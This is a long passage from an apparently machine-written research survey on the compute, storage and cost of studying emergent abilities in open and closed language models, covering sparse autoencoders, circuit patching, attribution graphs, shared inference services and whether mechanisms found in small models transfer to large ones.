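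Olmicro is meant as a modern replacement. According to Ai2, even the smallest model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, and it was trained with only about 10²¹ FLOP. This supports the suspicion that the 7-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla family failed because of its training data. But four-fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, meaning they carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at individual tokens. Attention heads in the remaining layers may have different roles from those in ordinary transformers, so the family is less suitable for checking mechanisms found in them.

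*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer family of models from Ai2, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released every training stage, checkpoint and item of data for them. K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, may be a much larger option. MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, released it in September. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the release includes intermediate checkpoints, and IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* confirms this for the 7-billion-parameter model. But *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* stated that the largest model's checkpoints, data and training code would be released later, so anyone planning to use it should check which files are available.

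Other developers release larger models but usually only the final weights:

| Model | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 6ND, with 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Estimate by Epoch AI |
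| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6ND, with 15.6 trillion tokens |

Llama 3.1, from 2024, used the most compute of the four because all its parameters are active for every token. Newer models have more parameters in total, but that isn't enough to calculate their training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October release.

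### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. Requiring the open model to have the higher score increases the average lag to six months. The average gap in the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

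The lag between open and closed models varies widely between abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the average lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

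Another objection, from the newsletter Interconnects, is that the index tests models in simple, standard set-ups, while developers train them to work inside specialised coding tools. The measured gap may therefore differ from the gap in ordinary use.

An average is even less useful for an emergent ability, because two models with the same index score may differ in whether they have it. A researcher therefore has to test for the ability in each candidate model. The estimate also covers only the release of final weights, and fully open models arrive even later. *K2-V2* (2025) presents what its developers call the strongest fully open model, but in December 2025 that model only approached the performance of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from earlier that year.

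### Abilities first examined inside closed models

Companies can study their own models before anyone else has a comparable one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) investigated whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states. In one type of experiment, Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything. In some scenarios, the models detected the concept and named it correctly. Some could also distinguish text they had written from text the experimenter had inserted into their responses.

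This experiment requires changing a model's activations, which nobody can do through an ordinary query service. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, generally did best, but he calls the ability highly unreliable and says the results depend on post-training in complex ways. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for either model, so outsiders can't plot their results against compute. The result suggests emergence but doesn't establish a threshold.

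Others soon turned to open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites an open-source replication from November 2025, a month after Lindsey first published the experiments, and a December post titled *Small models can introspect, too*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, cites public code for studying the ability in open models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) also uses models with public parameters.

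Researchers still dispute what these experiments measure. Lederman and Mahowald take a position on this in their title, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a paper by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel that offers a "reality check". If small models do have the ability, it isn't emergent by the definition based on scale, and Claude was merely the first model in which someone looked for it.

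A second example is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain does most of its processing unconsciously and makes a small part of it widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations a language model can put into words form a similar workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the thoughts a person can describe and control.

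Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose model of the brain inspired much of it. Commentators can judge the reasoning and the published data, but to check the measurements they would need either Anthropic's parameters or an open model with the same structure.

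### How serious the limit is

One view is that the compute requirement leaves the most important abilities to the companies that train the largest models. The cyber figures support this view, since the lag is longer than average for an ability with serious security implications. Companies may also keep their strongest models unreleased, and outsiders can lose the access they have. NDTV reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026 because of security concerns. A researcher who has downloaded a model's parameters, by contrast, can keep using them. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that researchers are "left studying a black box" without parameters, training data and methods.

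The opposite view is that open models now suffice for most questions. A lag of four to seven months is short compared with the time it takes to understand a mechanism. Of the three Chinchilla sizes, only the 70-billion-parameter model could pick the right letter, but a public model with 275 million parameters now answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. Ai2 also reports that independent researchers have used its models and data to find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and the origins of some reasoning abilities. Ai2 produces open models, so it has an interest in this argument, but outsiders could not have answered these questions through prompts alone.

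All the open-weight models in the second table were trained with more compute than the highest threshold that Wei and colleagues listed in 2022, which was 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Word in Context. The training compute of OLMo 2, which has public checkpoints and data, exceeded every other threshold in the earlier selection. Thresholds vary between families, so a given model may still lack an ability, but its training compute is no longer a good reason to expect that.

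The largest Pythia model trained repeatedly, with ten random seeds, used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per run, less than a thousandth of OLMo 2's compute. That exceeds only one of the thresholds in that selection, the one for eight-digit addition after fine-tuning. So for nearly all the classic emergent abilities, outsiders can study how a finished model works, and often how the ability formed in one run, but not how reliably training produces it. For the newest abilities of closed models, they may have to wait to study even the mechanism.

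A researcher should therefore decide which question to answer before picking a model, then look for the smallest model that clearly passes the test and comes with the files needed to answer that question, partly because smaller models need less memory. It helps if a smaller model in the same family fails the test, as the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla did, because comparing the two can show which part of the ability the smaller one lacks.

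## What it costs to examine a large model

The smallest model with a given ability may have 70 billion parameters, as in the Chinchilla study. A university group can afford to run a model of that size and trace a circuit in it. Training sparse autoencoders on every layer costs far more, and repeating a training run to see how an ability forms can cost even more.

### A budget for 70 billion parameters

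The estimates below assume a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, so one GPU-hour is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Poorly tuned code can take several times as long.

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB and just fit on two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A trillion parameters take up 2 TB and need 25 such GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out that a researcher working with a model of more than 70 billion parameters also has to fit the experiment into code that splits the model across several machines. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the memory needed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 1.56 TB, or about 0.56 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters would fit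 on eight of the same GPUs.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires activations from billions of tokens. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which means that each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token. For one layer and a billion tokens, that comes to

8,192 × 2 bytes × 10⁹ = 16 TB

The activations from all 80 layers for four billion tokens fill 5.2 petabytes (PB). Generating them takes one forward pass over the text, or 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

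Researchers could instead generate the activations during training without storing them. This makes sense if they know all the settings in advance, but they usually want to train again with different ones. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as generating them again. The disks also have to be fast, because training one autoencoder on a 9-billion-parameter model required reading more than 1 GiB a second.

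The autoencoder itself has two parts. An encoder turns the 8,192 numbers into values for a million features, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder reconstructs the original numbers by adding up the directions of the active features. Each part has 8,192 × 10⁶ parameters, so together they have about 16 billion. If training computes every feature for every token, the 6ND rule gives

6 × (16.4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

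For 80 layers this comes to 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's training compute. Code that skips the inactive features can use less compute.

The next table compares these figures with those for a dense model with a trillion parameters. A dense transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so 128 layers with a width of 25,600 give about a trillion.

| | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters, dense |
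|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| Activations, one layer, 1 billion tokens | 16 TB | 51 TB |
| Activations, all layers, 4 billion tokens | 5.2 PB | 26 PB |
| Generating those activations | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP (390 GPU-hours) | 8.0 × 10²¹ FLOP (5,600 GPU-hours) |
| Autoencoder for one layer | 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (270 GPU-hours) | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP (850 GPU-hours) |
| Autoencoders for all layers | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP (22,000 GPU-hours) | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP (110,000 GPU-hours) |

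The weights grow fourteenfold, but the autoencoders grow only fivefold, because their size depends on the model's width and number of layers.

The largest open models are mixtures of experts. The increase can be smaller still for these models, because extra experts add parameters without adding width. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B has a width of 2,048, the same as Qwen3-1.7B. The interpretability company Goodfire collected activations from one layer of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking (*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*). The activations for three billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. The 70-billion-parameter model in the budget needs 16 kilobytes per token before compression.

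However, a million features may be too few for the larger model. Goodfire expects large models to encode more concepts and finer distinctions, and the Qwen team made some of the autoencoders for its mixture-of-experts models four times as wide as the standard ones. Autoencoders with more features also need more training text. Lieberum and colleagues trained their narrowest autoencoders on 4 billion tokens and those with a million features on 16 billion. With 16 billion tokens, the 80 autoencoders in the budget would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 40% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

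### Finding the circuit

Circuit finding can be much cheaper, depending on how finely the researcher divides the model. Patching each of Chinchilla's heads and MLPs separately takes 5,200 forward passes per prompt. With prompts of 100 tokens, a pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. For 128 prompts, the totals are:

| What the researcher patches | Passes per prompt | Total FLOP | GPU-hours |
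|---|---|---|---|
| Each head and MLP | 5,200 | 9.3 × 10¹⁸ | 6 |
| Each head and MLP, one token position at a time | 520,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 650 |
| Each active feature, with 100 active per token and layer | 800,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,000 |
| Each connection between two components | 13 million | 2.4 × 10²² | 17,000 |

In a dense model with a trillion parameters, every pass costs 14 times as much and there are usually more components to patch.

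Almost anyone can afford the work in the first row. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched a batch of 32 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B in about a third of a second on a machine with four H100s. At that rate, patching all 1,056 of the model's heads and MLPs one at a time would take about six minutes.

Attribution patching replaces the separate passes with an estimate from the gradient, which measures how much the score for the answer would change with a tiny change in each activation:

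estimated effect ≈ (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components, positions and features at once. Together they take about as much compute as four forward passes. For 128 prompts, that is 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 18 seconds on one GPU.

The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, an assumption that fails when a component is saturated. Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to one of two tokens, and patching would lower that token's attention score by 6. The gradient predicts that attention to the token would fall to about 93%, but it would fall to about 20%. A researcher who trusted the estimate could discard an important head. It is safer to shortlist components with the gradient, then patch those directly and test a sample of the rest.

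Direct tests can then take most of the computing time. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), finding circuits of features in Gemma-2-2B with attribution patching took 10 hours. Strengthening or weakening groups of features to measure their influence took about 240 GPU-hours. The two steps have different purposes, so the ratio doesn't measure how much compute attribution patching saved. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the same experiments would take about 27 times as many operations.

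### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the output as a model processed a particular prompt. To build one, researchers usually replace each MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates the MLP's computation instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. This makes the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another linear, so they can calculate it without patching. They then prune the graph to the features that most affect the output.

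Training the transcoders takes the most compute. A feature may be spread over several layers, and separate transcoders would then represent it several times. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting each feature contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one, but a model with 80 layers then needs 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 decoders instead of 80. With a million features per layer at a width of 8,192, the decoders alone would have about 27 trillion parameters, while 80 separate transcoders would have 1.3 trillion, including their encoders.

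In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, but not for those with 4, 12 or 27 billion. They skipped inactive features to keep the number of operations roughly proportional to the number of layers. The number of transcoder parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers, so they had to divide the decoders among many chips. For the three larger models, they released single-layer transcoders and a multi-layer tool covering only four layers. In their comparison on the 1-billion-parameter model, the cross-layer version needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence on the answer.

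Fixing the attention patterns is a particular disadvantage when studying emergent abilities, since the right patterns were what the earlier Pythia checkpoints lacked. A graph that takes those patterns as given doesn't show how the model produces them, so researchers have to study that through patching or a separate analysis of the heads.

### What large projects have covered

Anthropic and OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024. Lieberum and colleagues note that such projects covered a single layer and were hard for other researchers to build on because the models were closed. Gemma Scope was meant as an open alternative. It has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ in how many features are active at once, and more than 30 million features in total.

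The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and 20 pebibytes of storage. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models that the project covered fully. This compute is twice the budget above for a model with 70 billion parameters. The budget allows for one successful attempt per layer, whereas Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders at three places in each layer and repeated the training with different settings. To save compute, they trained autoencoders with a million features on only three layers of each model.

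Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. That is close to the 1.3 trillion parameters in the budget's 80 autoencoders.

Much larger models have received far less coverage. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two open autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. R1 appears to be the largest model with autoencoders that anyone can download, and Kimi K2 Thinking appears to be the largest for which anyone has reported training one.

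| Source | Models | Layers covered | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | All in the two smaller models, three in the largest | 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion | All | 16,000 to 1 million features per autoencoder |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion | All | 32,000 to 128,000 features per autoencoder |
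| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | One | One autoencoder for general reasoning, one for mathematics |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | One | 3 billion tokens |

For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire modified software designed to serve many users at once, and a machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second. Ten such machines finished in six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. With a less efficient method, the same hardware would have taken close to a week. A well-funded academic group could therefore examine one layer of a trillion-parameter model, if it has the engineers.

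Researchers judge how well these autoencoders work in two ways. They measure the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction fails to explain, and how much the model's next-token loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Both results improve as more features are allowed to be active, so neither means much unless that number is also reported. The two measures can also disagree. Lieberum and colleagues found similar shares of unexplained variation at all three places in a layer, but the loss rose more when they replaced the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They suggest that small errors there do more damage because all later layers depend on it.

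### Watching an ability form

All these costs concern a finished model. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, once for each of ten seeds, takes

10 × 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The runs would take 2.7 times GPT-3's training compute, or about 580,000 GPU-hours, which is just over a year on 64 GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, they would cost $1.75 million, and the autoencoders in the 70-billion-parameter budget would cost about $800 for one layer or $65,000 for all 80.

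Training ten dense models with a trillion parameters each, on 20 tokens per parameter, would take 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 830 million GPU-hours, or $2.5 billion at $3 per GPU-hour.

Examining every checkpoint takes more compute. An autoencoder with 65,536 features for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 9 GPU-hours to train on 4 billion tokens, if the model's width is 4,096. With 100 checkpoints from each of the ten runs, one layer takes 9,000 GPU-hours and all 32 layers take 290,000, half as much as training the models. Separately trained autoencoders also have their features in different orders, so someone has to match the features up. Examining only the checkpoints on either side of a change in the score, as Baherwani and colleagues did, takes much less compute.

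### Ways to spend less

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, is a shared service that lets researchers examine open models without a large machine of their own. It keeps the models loaded on GPUs at the University of Illinois. A researcher writes an experiment with the Python package NNsight, which sends NDIF a description of the changes to make while the model runs. NDIF makes them and returns only the requested results. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF was faster than a dedicated machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more, because the researcher didn't have to load the weights.

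NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models, and NDIF offers to load others, including checkpoints, on request. NDIF gives out free access keys, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded machines are for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator.

Users of a hosted service are limited to the models it offers and lose access if it shuts down. NDIF has no closed models such as Claude. Goodfire used to offer a demo and a programming interface for steering Llama 3 through the model's features, but it has deprecated both, according to a February 2026 note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Hosted services are also better suited to experiments with a few hundred prompts than to collecting petabytes of activations.

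Even so, hosting may be useful for more than its modest savings. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those from February 2023 onward studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU. They suspect that engineering difficulties were partly to blame, because more capable open models already existed.

Researchers who use released autoencoders don't have to pay to train their own. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers a model of the size in the budget, and *Qwen-Scope* includes the small but heavily trained Qwen3-1.7B. Running the model can still be an obstacle. Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire's download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, provides databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature.

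A released autoencoder may also lack the features that matter for an ability, because someone else chose its layer, width and training text. Gemma Scope's autoencoders performed worst on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, which Lieberum and colleagues attribute to training on mostly English text. A feature that is active once in 10 million tokens would appear only about 400 times in 4 billion tokens. But autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version as those trained on the chat version, so a post-trained model doesn't always need new ones.

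Examining only a few layers also saves compute. Training autoencoders on four layers out of 80 takes a twentieth of the compute needed to train them on every layer, although generating the activations still means running the model up to the last of the four. This could miss a step that happens in another layer. Patching whole layers first takes little compute and can show which layers to examine.

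Linear probes take less compute than any autoencoder. A probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to predict a label such as whether the model will answer correctly. For a layer of width 8,192, it has 8,193 adjustable numbers. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 labelled prompts of 100 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about six GPU-minutes. However, the researcher has to know what to look for, and a successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show whether the model uses it. With fewer examples than adjustable numbers, a probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so it has to be tested on prompts that were not used to fit it.

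### Reading millions of features

The 80 autoencoders in the budget have 80 million features. At one minute per feature, reading them all would take one person about 670 working years. A language model can do the reading instead. In the test that McDougall and colleagues used, a model is given texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, and writes a description. It then uses that description to sort a shuffled set of texts. If a 70-billion-parameter model processes 5,000 tokens for each feature, describing all 80 million takes 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 39,000 GPU-hours. This is more compute than training the autoencoders takes, but it can still be bought.

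More compute doesn't establish that the features are the right units. In wider autoencoders, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, and some of the new ones may be common combinations of concepts that the narrower autoencoder already represented separately. Researchers have no agreed measure of which version is better. They also have to intervene on a feature to find out what it does, because a description of when it is active doesn't show its effect.

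Studying a single ability doesn't require reading every feature. *Qwen-Scope* describes a contrastive method that ranks features by the difference in their average activation between texts with the property of interest and texts without it. The Qwen team used a simpler ranking, by activation strength, when a model answering in English slipped into Chinese. A feature for Chinese text stood out, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. An emergent ability is harder to isolate with the contrastive method, because the prompts a model solves may also be shorter or easier than those it fails, and the ranking will reflect those differences too.

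Methods that work on one model may also need changes on another. Goodfire tried to steer R1 from the start of its reasoning, as it would an ordinary model, but this failed. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". With some features, steering more strongly made R1 return to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire had hypotheses about both effects but had not yet investigated their causes systematically.

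## Studying the ability in a smaller model instead

Researchers who can't afford to examine a large model can sometimes find the same ability in a small one, or train a small one to have it. The right method depends on why small models lack the ability. The skill may be too rare in their training text, or training may have stopped too soon. Ordinary text may not show enough of how to do the task, or the answer may take more steps in sequence than the model has layers. A small model that passes a test of the ability is a useful substitute only if it solves the task the same way as the large one, which researchers have to check separately.

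### Adding examples and training for longer

If a small model can't learn a skill because its training data has too few examples, researchers can add more. With frequent examples, small OLMo models learned some tasks that only larger ones could learn from rare examples. At the extreme, a model can be trained on the task alone. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000. The checkpoints it then studied had scored above 97% on new sums, far higher than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

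Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had applied the same idea to English in *TinyStories* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words a small child would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write several fluent, consistent paragraphs.

Besides having no other tasks to learn, the addition models had an easier format. They wrote the units digit first, so they could work out each carry before they needed it. A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from digits it hasn't written yet.

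If a small model's training stopped too soon for the ability to appear, the researcher can look for a model that trained for longer, such as Qwen3-0.6B, which passes MMLU despite its size. Downloading such a model takes much less compute than extending a training run, and more training may not work, since some small Pythia runs never learned to copy.

Longer training can also change how a model performs a task it has already learned. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined small transformers that another group had trained only to add. In an undertrained checkpoint, continuous bridges joined the activations for neighbouring answer digits, as they do in the general model Qwen3-4B. The activations formed more isolated clusters in the fully trained checkpoint, which made it a worse stand-in for Qwen3-4B in this respect, although it added more accurately.

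A different architecture can also make learning easier. Baherwani and colleagues found that an MLP-Mixer, a network without ordinary attention, was an order of magnitude better than a transformer at learning which bits matter in their parity task. But a mechanism found in a network without attention heads may have no counterpart in a transformer.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation helps when ordinary text contains too few complete solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions written with the help of DeepSeek's large reasoning model R1. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. At 32 billion parameters, a distilled model solved 72.6%, while one trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%.

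The smallest student started from a Qwen model that had already trained heavily on mathematics, so its ability doesn't come from distillation alone. It trained on R1's written solutions and not on R1's activations, so it may reproduce the steps using different internal computations.

Researchers can also compress the large model by storing its parameters less precisely. Berti and colleagues review work in which performance collapses suddenly beyond a certain degree of compression, though larger models tolerate more compression. A compressed model is easier to load, but it has just as many attention heads and layers to trace.

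### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a small model on a single task removes most of the competition from other tasks that kept the model from learning it during pre-training. Huang and colleagues point out that developers can often teach a small model afterwards what it failed to learn from the original training mixture. The small models that learned from synthetic documents to combine word endings are an example.

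*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. This offers some reassurance if the small model already had a weak version of the ability. If it didn't have the ability at all, fine-tuning must create the mechanism, which may not match the one that pre-training creates in a larger model.

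Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward. If a model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts and makes eight attempts at each question, fewer than one question in a thousand will get a correct answer, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

Jiayi Pan and colleagues found a minimum model size in their *TinyZero* project (2025), which used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 base models a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model with 0.5 billion parameters guessed an answer and stopped, while models with 1.5 billion or more learned to try several combinations and check them. This is a limit for one training recipe and one game, and a researcher might get past it by first fine-tuning the smallest model on a few worked solutions.

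*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) cites evidence from Venhoff and colleagues that base models often already contain the mechanisms that reasoning models use, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use them productively. If so, researchers may be able to study those mechanisms in the base model. This would also help explain why reinforcement learning achieves little in a model too small to have them.

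### Writing out the steps

If a model has too few layers to compute the answer in one pass, it can write down intermediate results. Dalton tested this on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers with three versions of Olmo-3-7B, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Only the last version did significantly better with written steps than without them, by 6.2 percentage points, but its gain was not significantly larger than the first version's.

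The comparison covers only problems for which a model finished both answers. The final version often failed to stop writing on six-digit sums, and leaving those cases out may make its steps look more useful than they are.

Dalton then gave each version the steps that the others had written. All three did better with steps from the final version, and they scored about the same as one another when given the same steps. Reinforcement learning had improved the model's ability to write the steps more than its ability to use them. A small model may therefore be able to finish a calculation from steps it could not have written itself.

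Having a model write out its steps makes part of the calculation visible, but it also changes the calculation that needs explaining. If a small model writes down every carry, studying it can't show how a large model handles carries when it gives the answer directly, so the two models should answer in the same format.

### The same score from a different mechanism

Two models can get the same sums right by different methods. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes addition as a sequence of subtasks: adding the two digits in a column, deciding whether the column to the right produces a carry, and using that carry. Long chains of carries require information to pass through several columns.

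Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models add numbers using a shortcut that looks only one column ahead. In 345 + 457, a model writing the hundreds digit would look at the tens column, where 4 + 5 = 9. That column produces a carry only if the units column does, so the shortcut can't determine whether there is one. If the model assumes no carry, it begins the answer with 7, but the correct answer is 802.

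Random tests rarely expose this. The tens digits of two random numbers add up to 9 only 10% of the time, and the units produce a carry in 45% of those cases. A model that always assumed no carry when the tens digits add up to 9 would still get more than 95% of hundreds digits right on random three-digit sums. *Shattered Compositionality* therefore also used sums in which every column produces the largest possible carry, such as 999 + 999, and sums close to a digit boundary. Its small models remained generally accurate, but their accuracy fell as they had to add more numbers, especially on these two kinds of sum.

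Small models may also acquire mechanisms that large ones lack. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that separators help small transformers trained only on multiplication learn to carry. It contrasts this with work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that pre-trained language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers, and found no circuit dedicated to passing carries.

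One model can even use several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that averaging over all examples can merge them into a single circuit that describes none of them well. In one of its experiments, a circuit for problems with three numbers also worked for those with two, but a researcher who had studied only the easier two-number problems would have found a circuit that failed on three.

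### How to test whether a mechanism transfers

1. State the mechanism as a prediction before looking at the larger model. "Head 5 in layer 9 matters" can't be tested elsewhere, because another model's heads have a different arrangement. A testable prediction specifies what information the model represents, where in the text it moves, which mistakes should follow and what an intervention should change.
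2. Look for the mechanism in models of increasing size, preferably from one family with the same training data. If it disappears between two neighbouring sizes, the researcher knows where to look for the change.
3. Intervene on it at each size, since a probe alone can't show that the model uses the information. The right part of the answer should change and the rest should stay the same.
4. Compare the largest model that fails the task with the smallest that succeeds. The mechanism, or an essential part of it, should be missing from the first. If both models have all of it, something else explains the difference in their scores.

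Checking a prediction takes much less compute than finding a circuit from scratch. Patching 20 suspected components takes 20 forward passes per prompt, compared with 5,200 for all of Chinchilla's heads and MLPs.

The last comparison is harder between sizes than between checkpoints of one model, because a researcher can't directly copy activations between models of different widths. But an attention pattern has the same shape in any two models that split the text into the same tokens, so a researcher could try copying one from the larger model into the smaller, as Baherwani and colleagues did between checkpoints. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the smaller model's head may read or pass on different information.

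### Mechanisms across sizes and families

According to Shao and colleagues, a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues found that similar algorithms recur across training checkpoints and model sizes, although the components that carry them out vary. This recurrence is the best reason to expect small models to be informative about larger ones. Because the components vary, researchers should compare what they do rather than where they are.

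Shao and colleagues tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They scored the importance of each attention head and MLP in the small model, then trained a table of weights to convert those scores into scores for the large model's components. To train the table, they ran the large model on a corrupted prompt, partly restored the components with high predicted scores, and adjusted the table's weights until the original output returned.

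They judged each circuit by how much of the model's performance it preserved, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The results for multiple-choice questions were:

| Small model → large model | Untrained mapping | Trained mapping | Circuit found directly in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
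| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

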